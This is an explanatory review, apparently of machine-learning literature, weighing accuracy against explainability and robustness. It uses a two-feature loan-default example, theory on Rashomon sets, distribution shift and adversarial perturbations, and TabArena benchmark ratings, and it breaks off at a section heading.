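# Accuracy, explainability and robustness in machine learning, and the cost and reliability of Shapley value explanations

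## Background: three properties wanted of a model, and two ways to get explanations

A predictive model is a rule for guessing something unknown about a case from recorded facts, called features. Lenders use such models to estimate which applicants will default, hospitals to estimate which patients will be readmitted, and American courts to estimate which defendants will reoffend. In machine learning, a computer works out the rule from past cases. The rule can be a formula that fits on an index card or a network with millions of numbers.

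People who rely on a model usually want it to be accurate, want to understand how it gets its results, and want it to keep working when circumstances change. Flexible models often predict better than simple ones, but nobody can see directly how they work, and they may fail when the data change. People often keep the flexible model and compute explanations of its predictions afterwards, most often with Shapley values, which come from a game theory formula for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Researchers have argued for some 25 years about whether the three goals conflict, and more recently about whether explaining predictions afterwards works.

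### A loan model with two features

Take a lender who records two yes/no facts about each applicant: a late payment in the past (L) and high debt (D), each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the risk of default, in percent, is 10 + 20L + 10D + 30LD, and that the lender's model has this exactly right. There are then four kinds of applicant:

| | Low debt (D = 0) | High debt (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
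| No late payment (L = 0) | 10 | 20 |
| Late payment (L = 1) | 30 | 70 |

The last term of the formula is an interaction, which means the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. A late payment adds 20 points of risk for somebody with low debt and 50 points for somebody with high debt.

### Accuracy, explainability, robustness

Accuracy here means how well a model predicts cases that were not used to build it. Analysts hold back some of their data, fit the model on the rest, and compare its predictions for the held-out cases with what happened. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, define accuracy as the average loss over held-out data, where the loss measures the distance between a prediction and the true value. The simplest measure is the error rate, the share of cases the model classifies wrongly. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is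 the chance that a randomly picked defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly picked non-defaulter; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average.

Even a flawless model can score well below perfect on all of these measures. If the four kinds of loan applicant are equally common, a lender who knows the exact risks and predicts default only for the 70% group still gets 22.5% of applicants wrong. The exact risks give an AUC of about 0.77 and an R² of about 0.24. The remaining error is noise, which comes from chance or from facts that nobody recorded.

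Explainability is harder to define. Grote and Buchholz follow the computer scientist Zachary Lipton in distinguishing transparency from post-hoc interpretability. A model is transparent if a person can follow the mechanism that produces its predictions. Post-hoc interpretability means that someone gives reasons for a prediction afterwards, without necessarily showing the mechanism. Both depend on how much a person has to take in. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out that no reader can understand a linear formula in which hundreds or thousands of features affect the prediction, even though each weight can be inspected.

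The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) sorts its literature by two kinds of robustness. It uses the term natural robustness for good performance under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. Adversarial robustness is good performance on inputs that somebody has altered, often only slightly, to change the prediction. The remedies also differ. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) treats small adversarial perturbations and larger distribution shifts as separate settings for training.

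Either problem can affect the loan model. In a recession, more applicants may carry high debt while the four risks in the table stay the same. This is covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. If late payers with low debt start to default at a rate of 50% instead of 30%, the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, which is concept shift, and the table is wrong. In an adversarial change, a late payer whose debt is just over the lender's limit could move a small balance elsewhere on the day of the application. This would change D from 1 to 0 and lower the estimated risk from 70% to 30%, though the applicant has hardly changed.

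### The families of models

Linear regression multiplies each feature's value by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant. Logistic regression passes the same kind of sum through an S-shaped curve to give a probability. Neither can reproduce the loan table from L and D alone. The linear formula allows only one late-payment effect, but the table has one for low debt and another for high debt. Logistic regression adds effects on the logarithm of the odds, so a late payment must multiply the odds of default by the same factor at both debt levels. In the table, it multiplies them by about 3.9 when debt is low and by about 9.3 when debt is high. An analyst can add the product LD as a third feature, but only if they know to look for it.

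A decision tree is a set of branching yes/no questions, with one prediction at the end of each branch. A tree with a question about late payment followed by one about debt reproduces the loan table exactly. With dozens of features, a single tree is either small and crude or too large to read, and the more accurate methods combine many trees. A random forest takes a majority vote among many trees, for example 100, each grown with some randomness. Gradient-boosted trees are a sum of trees built in sequence. In the simplest version in Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* (1999), the procedure starts from the average outcome, computes the error for each record, fits a small tree to those errors, adds that tree to the sum, and repeats. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer.

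Generalized additive models (GAMs) sit between the straight line and the forest. They keep the sum but replace each weight by a curve:

prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where each f depends on one feature only. (For probabilities the sum again goes through an S-shaped curve.) Risk can then fall with age and level off, which a fixed weight on age cannot express. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as open-source software, fits these curves by boosting. It works on one feature at a time, in rotation and in very small steps, so that the order of the features does not matter. It can also add terms for pairs of features, ten pairs by default according to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023), and one pair term is all the loan table needs. Each curve works as a lookup table, so a person can redo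 any prediction by looking up a handful of numbers and adding them.

The newest family is the tabular foundation model. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes the design behind TabPFN, a leading example, which is a network that its developers pretrain once on millions of synthetic tables. To use it on a new table, the analyst feeds in all the labelled rows along with the rows to predict, and the network makes its predictions in a single pass, without being fitted to that table. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) likens this to putting a few worked examples into a chatbot prompt. The model is harder to interpret than a forest because there is no formula specific to the table, only a general-purpose network and the data.

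### Two ways to get an explanation

One way is to use a model that a person can read. Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, although their own work is on the alternative. *DNAMite* (2024) offers a practical test, which is whether a collection of simple plots describes the model completely. A GAM and the loan table both pass. The explanation of such a model matches its calculation exactly because the two are the same thing.

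The alternative is to use a black-box model, one whose path from inputs to prediction is too complex to follow, and compute a separate post-hoc explanation after training. (Some writers also use "black box" for formulas that a company keeps secret, even simple ones.) A post-hoc explanation may not match the model accurately, and how well it matches is called its fidelity.

Three post-hoc methods are common. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average prediction changes as one feature takes different values while the other features keep the values they have in the data. If half of the loan applicants have high debt, the plot for late payment rises by 35 points, from 15 to 50, but no actual applicant's prediction changes by that amount. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), from Ribeiro and colleagues, explains one prediction by making many altered copies of the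 record, collecting the black box's predictions for them, and fitting a short linear formula to those predictions, with the most weight on the copies nearest the original. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), from Lundberg and Lee, gives each feature its Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when that feature's value becomes known, taken over all orders in which the features could be revealed. LIME and SHAP are both feature attribution methods, which explain a prediction by giving each feature one number.

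### How the trade-off came to be assumed, and disputed

The idea that accuracy and readability conflict is older than any of these tools. Its best-known statement is in *Statistical Modeling*, where the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) divided his field into two cultures. By his rough estimate, 98% of statisticians assumed a form for the process behind the data, typically a linear one, and drew conclusions from the fitted weights. The other 2% treated the process as unknown and judged a model by its predictions on test data. Breiman sided with the 2%, but argued that their more accurate models were harder to interpret: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors."

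Breiman's evidence came from comparing single decision trees with random forests. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. A judge shown a tree of delays in Colorado's criminal courts immediately recognised a district that had been slow to process cases. Forests cut the single tree's error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition task, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes records. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards, which is roughly what LIME and SHAP later did.

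Charts popularised the idea that models that perform better are harder to explain. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI in 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha described "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability and illustrated it with a graph that placed deep learning at high performance and decision trees at high explainability. They called the graph notional, and it plots no measurements.

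In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) criticized that graph because its axes have no units and because comparing a 1984 tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network would prove little anyway. Rudin called the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. On data with meaningful features, Rudin argued, methods usually differ little in performance, and a readable model lets the analyst find and fix mistakes in the data. In a project on electrical-grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, whereas interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains. Rudin also reports that three rules about age, sex and prior offences predict reoffending as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use and that can require more than 130 inputs.

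### Three positions

Those who claim that more accurate models are less explainable usually qualify the claim. Breiman wrote "generally", and Gunning and Aha wrote "often". The claim is strongest when there are many interactions and plenty of data. Lundberg and Lee start from it, observing that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. The claim is also true almost by definition if "explainable" means very small. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) concede that making a model sparser nearly always reduces its accuracy somewhat, particularly when it is made extremely sparse.

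The rival view is that interpretable models are usually as accurate as black boxes, at least on tables of meaningful features. In a direct reply to Breiman, Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that he compared forests with the wrong models: linear models, and trees from an algorithm that never searched for the best tree. Rudin also draws on Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he named the Rashomon effect. If there are that many good models, Rudin reasons, some of them are probably simple. The argument depends on noise, which is what makes so many models perform about equally well, and Rudin accepts that it is weaker where the inputs determine the answer. Breiman's figures partly fit this. The forest won easily at recognizing letters from images, where there is little noise, and only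 barely on diabetes data, which are noisy. But it also halved the error on breast-cancer records, from 5.9% to 2.9%, so the pattern is not consistent. Much of the disagreement with the first camp is about whether a readable model means a three-rule list or can also be an EBM with thirty curves and ten pair plots.

Others think the choice is unnecessary, because a black box with good explanations suffices. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a method that can explain any model, including ones not yet invented, lets the analyst pick the most accurate one. They accept that no explanation short of the full model can be completely faithful, and require only that it be faithful near the case being explained. Rudin replies that this is not enough, because an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Even an explanation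 that matches the model's predictions could misstate how the model makes them. For example, it could reproduce the output from race when the model uses only age and criminal record.

Grote and Buchholz argue that a trade-off between two desirable properties exists only if nobody can have both and neither option is better in every relevant way. Rudin denies that accuracy and interpretability conflict on most tabular data. Defenders of post-hoc methods also deny a conflict, but only by accepting something weaker, an approximate explanation of the model instead of a mechanism people can read. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) still describe a field with two sides.

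Advocates of both approaches say theirs helps with robustness. Rudin and colleagues argue that when the data shift, users can troubleshoot a readable model on the spot, but a black box only with difficulty. Ribeiro and colleagues claim a similar benefit for explanations. They trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out accuracy did not reveal this problem because the held-out posts came from the same source and had the same pattern.

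## Theory: why flexible models predict better, and why they can fail when data change

The average error of a fitted model on new cases has three parts. Noise is the part that no model can remove. Approximation error arises because the family of models the analyst chose, such as linear formulas, may not contain the true relationship. Estimation error arises because the analyst has limited data and so rarely finds the best member of the family. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) defines approximation and estimation error as differences in R, the average loss on new cases:

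estimation error = R(fitted model) − R(best model in the family)

approximation error = R(best model in the family) − R(best possible predictor)

A more flexible model family usually has a smaller approximation error and a larger estimation error. Textbooks often describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance, though *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that the two ways of splitting the error are similar but not identical.

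### When flexibility pays

In the loan example, the true risk is 10 + 20L + 10D + 30LD. Suppose that late payment and high debt are independent and that half of the applicants have each. The best formula without the interaction is then 2.5 + 35L + 25D:

| Applicant | True risk | Best additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10 | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| Late payment only | 30 | 37.5 | +7.5 |
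| High debt only | 20 | 27.5 | +7.5 |
| Both | 70 | 62.5 | −7.5 |

The additive fit is off by 7.5 points for everybody, a squared error of 56.25 that more data cannot reduce. It still explains 89% of the variance in true risk. The loss is even harder to notice when predictions are compared with actual outcomes. Because each loan either defaults or is repaid, even predicting the exact risks leaves an average squared error of 1,675 (counting a default as 100 and a repaid loan as 0). Leaving out the interaction raises that error by about 3% and lowers R² from 0.24 to 0.21.

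A model that estimates the four risks separately has no approximation error, but it has to learn four numbers from the data instead of three. If the four groups are equally large, the fourth number adds about 1,675/n to the expected squared error, where n is the number of applicants in the training data. This equals the additive formula's approximation error of 56.25 when n is about 30. With fewer applicants, the additive formula predicts better on average even though it is wrong.

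The break-even point rises quickly with the number of features. With thirty yes/no features there are 435 pairs, and a lender who doesn't know which one matters and fits them all needs about 13,000 applicants before the same gain of 56.25 outweighs the extra estimation error. Boosted trees reduce this error by searching for the interactions that help and by learning in small steps, so the number of adjustable values in a model is only a rough guide to its estimation error. Flexibility helps most when interactions are strong, noise is low and data are plentiful.

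### Why many interactions defeat a short explanation

An additive model of 30 yes/no features needs 31 numbers. Terms for all pairs add 435 more, terms for all triples add 4,060, and a model with every possible interaction needs over a billion. Interactions also make the effect of any one feature harder to state. A late payment has two effects in the loan table, but if it interacted freely with ten other yes/no features, it could have 1,024.

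Any summary short enough to read has to average over these effects, as the partial dependence plot does when it shows a 35-point increase for a late payment, which matches no actual applicant. Feature attributions have the same difficulty even for a single applicant. An applicant with both problems has a risk 60 points higher than one with neither, but 30 of those points arise only when the problems occur together, so an attribution method has to divide them between the two features by some convention.

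These counts describe the worst case, though. A relationship can contain a strong interaction and still have a short description. The loan table, for example, can be described by a tree with two questions. The practical question is whether good predictions on real data require hundreds of interactions or only a few.

### When simple models are among the good ones

One reason to expect a handful is the Rashomon effect, the abundance of about equally good models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made this idea precise. They define the Rashomon set as all models in a family F whose training loss is within a tolerance θ of the lowest:

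Rashomon set = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

Here L̂ is the average loss on the training data and f̂ is the model that minimizes it. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that belongs to the set.

In the loan example there are 16 possible classifiers, since each can predict default or no default for each of the four groups. The best one predicts default only for applicants with both problems and has an error rate of 22.5%. Two others have error rates within the tolerance of 10 percentage points of the best, so the Rashomon ratio is 3/16. One predicts default for every late payer, and the other predicts that nobody will default. Both are simpler than the best classifier, but the one that never predicts default is useless to a lender, so the choice of tolerance matters a lot.

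Semenova and colleagues asked when the Rashomon set of a complex family must include members of a simpler family. In one of their theorems, the simpler family is a random sample from the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough to give the best simple model at least a 99% chance of performing nearly as well as the best complex one. If only 0.1% are good, the sample needs 5,156 models. Semenova and colleagues concede that this setting is artificial, because readable models are not a random sample of the complex family.

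A more realistic theorem instead requires that the loss change smoothly as the model changes, and that every model in the Rashomon set have a simple model nearby, meaning that their predictions differ by at most a small amount δ. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of models, meaning every model within δ of some central model, then it also contains the simple model near the centre, so that simple model is a good one. A Rashomon set with room for many separate balls contains many simple models, and their test performance should be close to their training performance because they come from a small family.

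The argument depends mainly on the requirement that a simple model lie nearby. The paper lists results from approximation theory that can establish this, but the "simple" model may have to be very complex. For a function made of N flat steps over d features, one result limits the gap to a constant times N^(−1/d). With ten features, halving that limit takes 1,024 times as many steps, which would make the model unreadable. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for real data and methods, so they suggest an indirect sign. If several different algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and looking for a readable model is probably worthwhile.

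They also found that, in all 52 public datasets they examined, the training error first fell and then levelled off as they allowed deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials. The Rashomon ratio began to drop when the error levelled off. Beyond that point, nearly all the models that the extra flexibility added were bad.

### Why noise makes simple models likelier

Data about people are often noisy, and Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that this is why simple models often do well on them. Their argument has four steps:

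1. Noise in the outcomes makes a model's loss vary more from case to case. They prove this for outcomes that flip at random with a fixed probability below one half, and for some less uniform kinds of noise.
2. More variable losses allow a larger gap between training error and true error. What they prove is that an upper limit on this gap rises with the variance, assuming a finite family of models.
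3. An analyst who tests models on held-out data notices the gap and moves to a simpler family. In a simulation of this step on four datasets, the best tree depth fell as the noise increased, and so did the best number of trees for boosting.
4. The simpler family has a higher Rashomon ratio. They prove this for complete decision trees on yes/no features, where adding a level lowers the ratio. The proof assumes that every leaf of a good tree classifies clearly more training cases rightly than wrongly, and that some of the features (at least as many as the tree has levels) cannot make a good model by themselves. On 19 real datasets, the ratio fell as trees or linear models became more complex.

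Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set directly. Suppose clerks record a random quarter of the loan outcomes wrongly. All differences in error rate between the 16 classifiers then halve, and with the same tolerance of 10 points, 6 qualify instead of 3. When Semenova and colleagues added up to 25% noise to the outcomes in 12 datasets and recomputed every good small tree, the number of good trees rose on average.

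The three newly qualifying loan classifiers are no better than before at predicting real defaults. The bad records only make them harder to distinguish from the best classifier. When the noise is clerical error, a complex model that looks no better on the recorded outcomes may still be better at predicting the true ones. This problem doesn't arise when the noise is chance in the world, such as whether a borrower happens to lose a job, because nobody can predict the outcome any better.

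*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that when outcomes are noisy, the analyst must simplify to avoid overfitting, even if a complex process generated the data. That seems right, but the simplified model may still be unreadable, as when an analyst goes from 500 boosted trees to 200. A high Rashomon ratio in a simple family means that many of its models perform nearly as well as the best one in that family, which may itself be worse than the best complex model. The analyst can rule that out only by testing on their own held-out data. Semenova and colleagues also say that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

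### When the mix of applicants changes

All of this assumes that new cases come from the same population as the training data. Suppose instead that a recession raises the shares of applicants with a late payment and with high debt from 50% to 90% each, while the two remain independent and the four risks stay the same. Now 81% of applicants have both problems. A model that has learned the four risks correctly needs no refit. The old additive formula is still off by 7.5 points for everybody, so its squared error remains 56.25. Refitting it to the new applicants gives −14.3 + 47L + 37D and lowers the squared error to 7.29. The refit is nearly exact for the 81%, but it predicts an impossible −14.3% for the 1% of applicants who have neither problem.

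The additive formula has this problem because it is misspecified, meaning that the true relationship lies outside its family. Its best fit is a compromise that depends on which applicants are common. This affects explanation as well as prediction. A lender who reads the coefficients would conclude that a late payment adds 35 points before the recession and 47 during it, although nothing about late payments has changed.

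So under pure covariate shift, a correct flexible model is more robust, and a simple model that leaves out an interaction loses accuracy. But the flexible model has to be correct for applicants who were rare or absent in the training data.

### Models that agree in training and differ afterwards

Suppose that in the training data L and D always agree, so that every applicant has both problems or neither. The lender sees only two groups, with risks of 10% and 70%. A tree that asks only about late payment fits them perfectly. So do a tree that asks only about debt, the linear rule 10 + 30L + 30D, and the true formula. Held-out data from the same source cannot separate these models, but they disagree about applicants with just one problem:

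| Applicant | True risk | Tree using L alone | Tree using D alone | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment only | 30 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| High debt only | 20 | 10 | 70 | 40 |

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training source. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, then determine which model it returns, and these models may perform very differently on data from other sources.

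A model can rely on a shortcut, a cue that works only in the training data, for two reasons. The first is that the shortcut improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite an image classifier for skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so ignoring it would have lowered the classifier's accuracy on those images, and any well-trained model would have had the same fault. The second reason is underspecification, where a model without the shortcut fits just as well but the training procedure does not favour that model. The trees that use one feature are an example of this.

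Simple models can also fit the same data in different ways that lead to different predictions. One of the paper's examples is the standard epidemic model, which has only two unknowns, the transmission rate and how long people stay infectious. Early case counts determine only how fast infections grow, which is the transmission rate minus one divided by the infectious period. A rate of 0.3 a day with a 10-day infectious period and a rate of 0.7 a day with a 2-day period both give growth of 0.2 a day. Yet at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 5% in the second.

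Linear models of genetic risk behave similarly. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so analysts pick one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure with different picks, using data from mostly British patients. The models performed about equally well on other British patients but varied much more on non-British patients, and performance in one group was only weakly related to performance in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135). They found the same pattern in large networks. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random starting numbers all scored close to 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, compared with 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions.

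This is another consequence of the Rashomon effect. If many models fit equally well, an analyst is more likely to find a readable one, but has less reason to believe that any particular one will work elsewhere. A readable model does make the problem easier to notice, since a loan officer can see that a tree ignores debt and object to it. But the officer still cannot learn from the training data how risky a late payer with low debt is.

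Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) state in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* that generalization under distribution shift is impossible without some assumption about the new data. When the training data don't settle the answer, they propose choosing the model whose worst error is smallest across all the answers that remain possible, and they work this out for linear models. The idea also applies to the loan example. If the lender assumes only that neither problem lowers anyone's risk, the risk for a late payer with low debt must lie between 10 and 70. The prediction with the smallest worst-case error is 40, which the linear rule also gives.

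### When the relationship itself changes

Under concept shift even a flexible model that was exactly right in training can lose to a linear one. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, show when this happens. They split the true relationship into a linear part, which is the same in the training environment and the new one, and a nonlinear remainder, which is gₛ in training and gₜ in the new environment. The flexible model has learned the linear part plus gₛ, and the linear model has learned only the linear part. In the new environment, their squared errors differ by

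error(flexible) − error(linear) = ‖gₛ‖² − 2⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩

where ‖gₛ‖² is the average square of gₛ and ⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ is the average product of gₛ and gₜ. The linear model wins if ⟨gₛ, gₜ⟩ is less than half of ‖gₛ‖², or roughly, if less than half of the nonlinear pattern carries over.

In the loan example, the additive fit misses by 7.5 points, which is the nonlinear remainder. If the interaction weakens until the remainder is 2.5 points, the linear model has a squared error of 6.25, while the flexible model, which still predicts a remainder of 7.5, has a squared error of 25. If the remainder shrinks only to 5 points, the linear model's squared error is 25 and the flexible model's is 6.25.

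The result assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in both environments, the linear part does not change, the remainders contain nothing that a linear formula could capture, and the noise averages zero for every combination of inputs. With limited data, the flexible model's larger estimation error raises the threshold above one half, under further assumptions that Lin and colleagues call strong. For the loan model, the threshold is about 0.65 with 100 training applicants. With 30 it reaches 1, so the linear model predicts as well as the flexible one even if nothing changes. This matches the break-even point found earlier.

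Real shifts will rarely meet these conditions exactly. For example, if late payers with low debt start to default at 50% instead of 30%, the linear part changes along with the interaction. The old additive formula still does slightly better than the old exact table in this case, with a squared error of 81.25 compared with 100, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Lin and colleagues suggest that nonlinear patterns may be less stable than linear ones because some relevant facts go unrecorded. A model uses the recorded features partly as proxies for these facts, and the quality of those proxies can differ between hospitals, periods or recording practices. Complex patterns are also harder to learn from imperfect measurements. If a true state and its recorded value are normally distributed with correlation r, a component of degree k in the relationship is multiplied by rᵏ. With r = 0.5, the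 linear component halves, the quadratic one falls to a quarter and the cubic one to an eighth. This makes complex patterns weaker but not unstable, and Lin and colleagues note that it doesn't make the true relationship linear.

The paper lists several cases in which its argument fails. A linear model that ignores a stable nonlinear relationship predicts worse. A misleading relationship can also be linear. A flexible model with suitable constraints may learn a nearly linear rule when the data support nothing more complex. The theorem also covers only squared error, so it doesn't apply directly to yes/no decisions. Lin and colleagues suggest increasing complexity gradually, with generalized additive models and models with a few interactions as intermediate options, and checking each gain in a different environment.

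Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, simulate data in which the outcome rises with a feature within every environment, but an unrecorded factor differs between environments. A linear regression on the pooled data wrongly learns that the outcome falls as the feature rises. Adding a feature that carries information about the hidden factor improves predictions in new environments, even if that feature has no causal effect. They also show that a change in one hidden factor can produce covariate shift and concept shift together. For a lender, a recession could cause both by pushing more people into debt and raising the risk of default at every level of debt.

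### Small deliberate changes to the input

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which no model can be both adversarially robust and accurate on ordinary inputs. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time. Many weak features each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η for class +1 or −η for class −1, where η is tiny. With 10,000 weak features, η can be 0.03.

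Each weak feature is nearly useless by itself, but the random variation cancels out in their average, which identifies the class more than 99% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06 here, can move the means of the weak features from η to −η. They then look exactly like those of the opposite class, so a classifier that uses their average is right less than 1% of the time. The strong feature, which is either +1 or −1, barely changes.

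By the theorem, any classifier with error at most δ on ordinary data has accuracy at most 19δ under attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate at most 76%. The limit comes from inputs whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features look like class −1. In ordinary data, almost all of these inputs are −1 cases from the 5% whose strong feature is wrong, so an accurate classifier has to predict −1. Under attack, the same inputs come from the 95% of +1 cases whose strong feature is right, so the classifier's prediction of −1 is wrong. The factor of 19 is 95 divided by 5.

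More data would not help, because the conflict lies in the data distribution. A simpler model would not help either, since the vulnerable classifier is just an average. Tsipras and colleagues did find that training image models to resist attacks benefits explainability, because the pixels that most affect the prediction then correspond better to what people see in the picture.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image data don't look like this. They call a distribution r-separated if examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart. For such data, they prove that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also resist every change smaller than r. The classifier picks the class nearest to the input. An unchanged example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After a change smaller than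 r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the prediction stays the same. The theorem doesn't apply to the construction by Tsipras and colleagues, because its classes overlap, since normal distributions have no limits.

Yang and colleagues then measured the separation between classes in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the closest pair of training images from different classes was 0.212 apart, while researchers usually test attacks of size 0.031. Classes in the other three datasets were also far enough apart once a few duplicate or mislabelled images were removed. Closer pairs may exist outside these samples, but they must be rare.

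A robust and accurate classifier therefore exists for such images in principle, but existing training methods don't find it. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy, which fell to 0% under attack. The most robust method they tried gave 84.7% accuracy and 52.3% under attack, even with a standard technique against overfitting. They attribute the remaining trade-off to training methods, not to the data.

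Other work suggests why such classifiers are hard to learn. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers two classes that a straight line can separate with a fixed margin. Any line between them classifies them perfectly, but only one keeps the full margin, and finding it takes examples close to the boundary. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also emphasizes the amount of training data. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers need overparameterization, meaning many more adjustable values than fitting the training data requires. If that holds generally, requiring resistance to small changes may favour large models over readable ones.

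The reply by Yang and colleagues doesn't help much with lending data. Two applicants can have identical records and different outcomes, so the distance between the classes is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. This noise makes simple models more likely to suffice, but it also removes the theorem's guarantee. The loan example also has a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suppose all four groups are equally common and everyone with high debt can hide it on the day of the application. The exact risk table has no error beyond noise when people report honestly, but a squared error of 425 when they all hide their debt. A model that uses only late payments has a squared error of 212.5 in both situations. Better training cannot remove this trade-off, because to guard against hidden debt the lender would have to give up information that is useful when applicants are honest.

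## Benchmarks: how much accuracy interpretable models give up

Researchers use benchmarks to find out how many interactions real data contain and whether a readable model can represent the ones that matter, since theory leaves both questions open. They fit many kinds of model to the same datasets and compare the errors on held-out cases.

Before 2025, most benchmarks on tabular data compared boosted trees with neural networks, and many left out the newer interpretable models. Their datasets were often unsuitable too. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) screened 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks by hand and kept only 51. They removed duplicates, data generated by formulas, very small datasets and tables derived from images, including at least 16 on handwritten digits or letters. Breiman's most striking result for forests, on letter recognition, also came from a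 table derived from images.

### TabArena

The 51 datasets range from 748 to 150,000 records and cover topics such as loan defaults, customer churn, house prices and the properties of molecules. The task is to predict a category in 38 of them and a number in 13. Erickson and colleagues ran 16 models, most of them with the default settings and with 200 random variations. They scored each model with its default settings, with its best settings ("tuned"), and as a weighted average of several versions with different settings ("tuned and ensembled"). The EBM's developers chose its range of settings, and its training sometimes ran past the one-hour limit set for the other models, so a poor set-up does not explain its score.

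The main ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every dataset is a match between each pair of models, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A 400-point lead means an expected win rate of about 91%, and a 100-point lead means 64%. Erickson and colleagues fixed the default random forest's rating at 1,000.

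| Model | Family | Elo, default | Elo, tuned and ensembled | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,246 | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| TabM | Neural network | 1,348 | 1,552 | 6.7% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,206 | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,432 | 1,489 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,229 | 1,446 | 9.1% |
| TabPFNv2 | Foundation model | 1,317 | 1,414 | 8.3% |
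| EBM | Additive, with pairs | 1,202 | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | Many trees | 1,000 | 1,201 | 14.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Linear | 856 | 919 | 30.6% |

(Improvability, given here for the tuned and ensembled versions, is the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than this model's, averaged over the datasets. TabPFNv2 could run on only 33 of the datasets. For the other 18 it gets the default forest's results, which pulls its rating down. On the 33 it came first by a large margin.)

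By these ratings, the EBM should beat linear models on about 90% of datasets and lose to LightGBM on about 80%. It should also beat a random forest 63% of the time, so on this benchmark a model that people can read does better than the kind Breiman held up as accurate but unreadable.

Much of the EBM's deficit appears only after tuning. With default settings, the EBM scores 1,202 and LightGBM 1,206, but tuning and ensembling add 326 points to LightGBM and only 90 to the EBM. A study that uses default settings can therefore report a tie between the two, even though LightGBM is clearly ahead after heavy tuning. The result also depends on which boosted trees the study uses, since CatBoost already scores 1,432 with its default settings.

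### From rankings to the size of the gap

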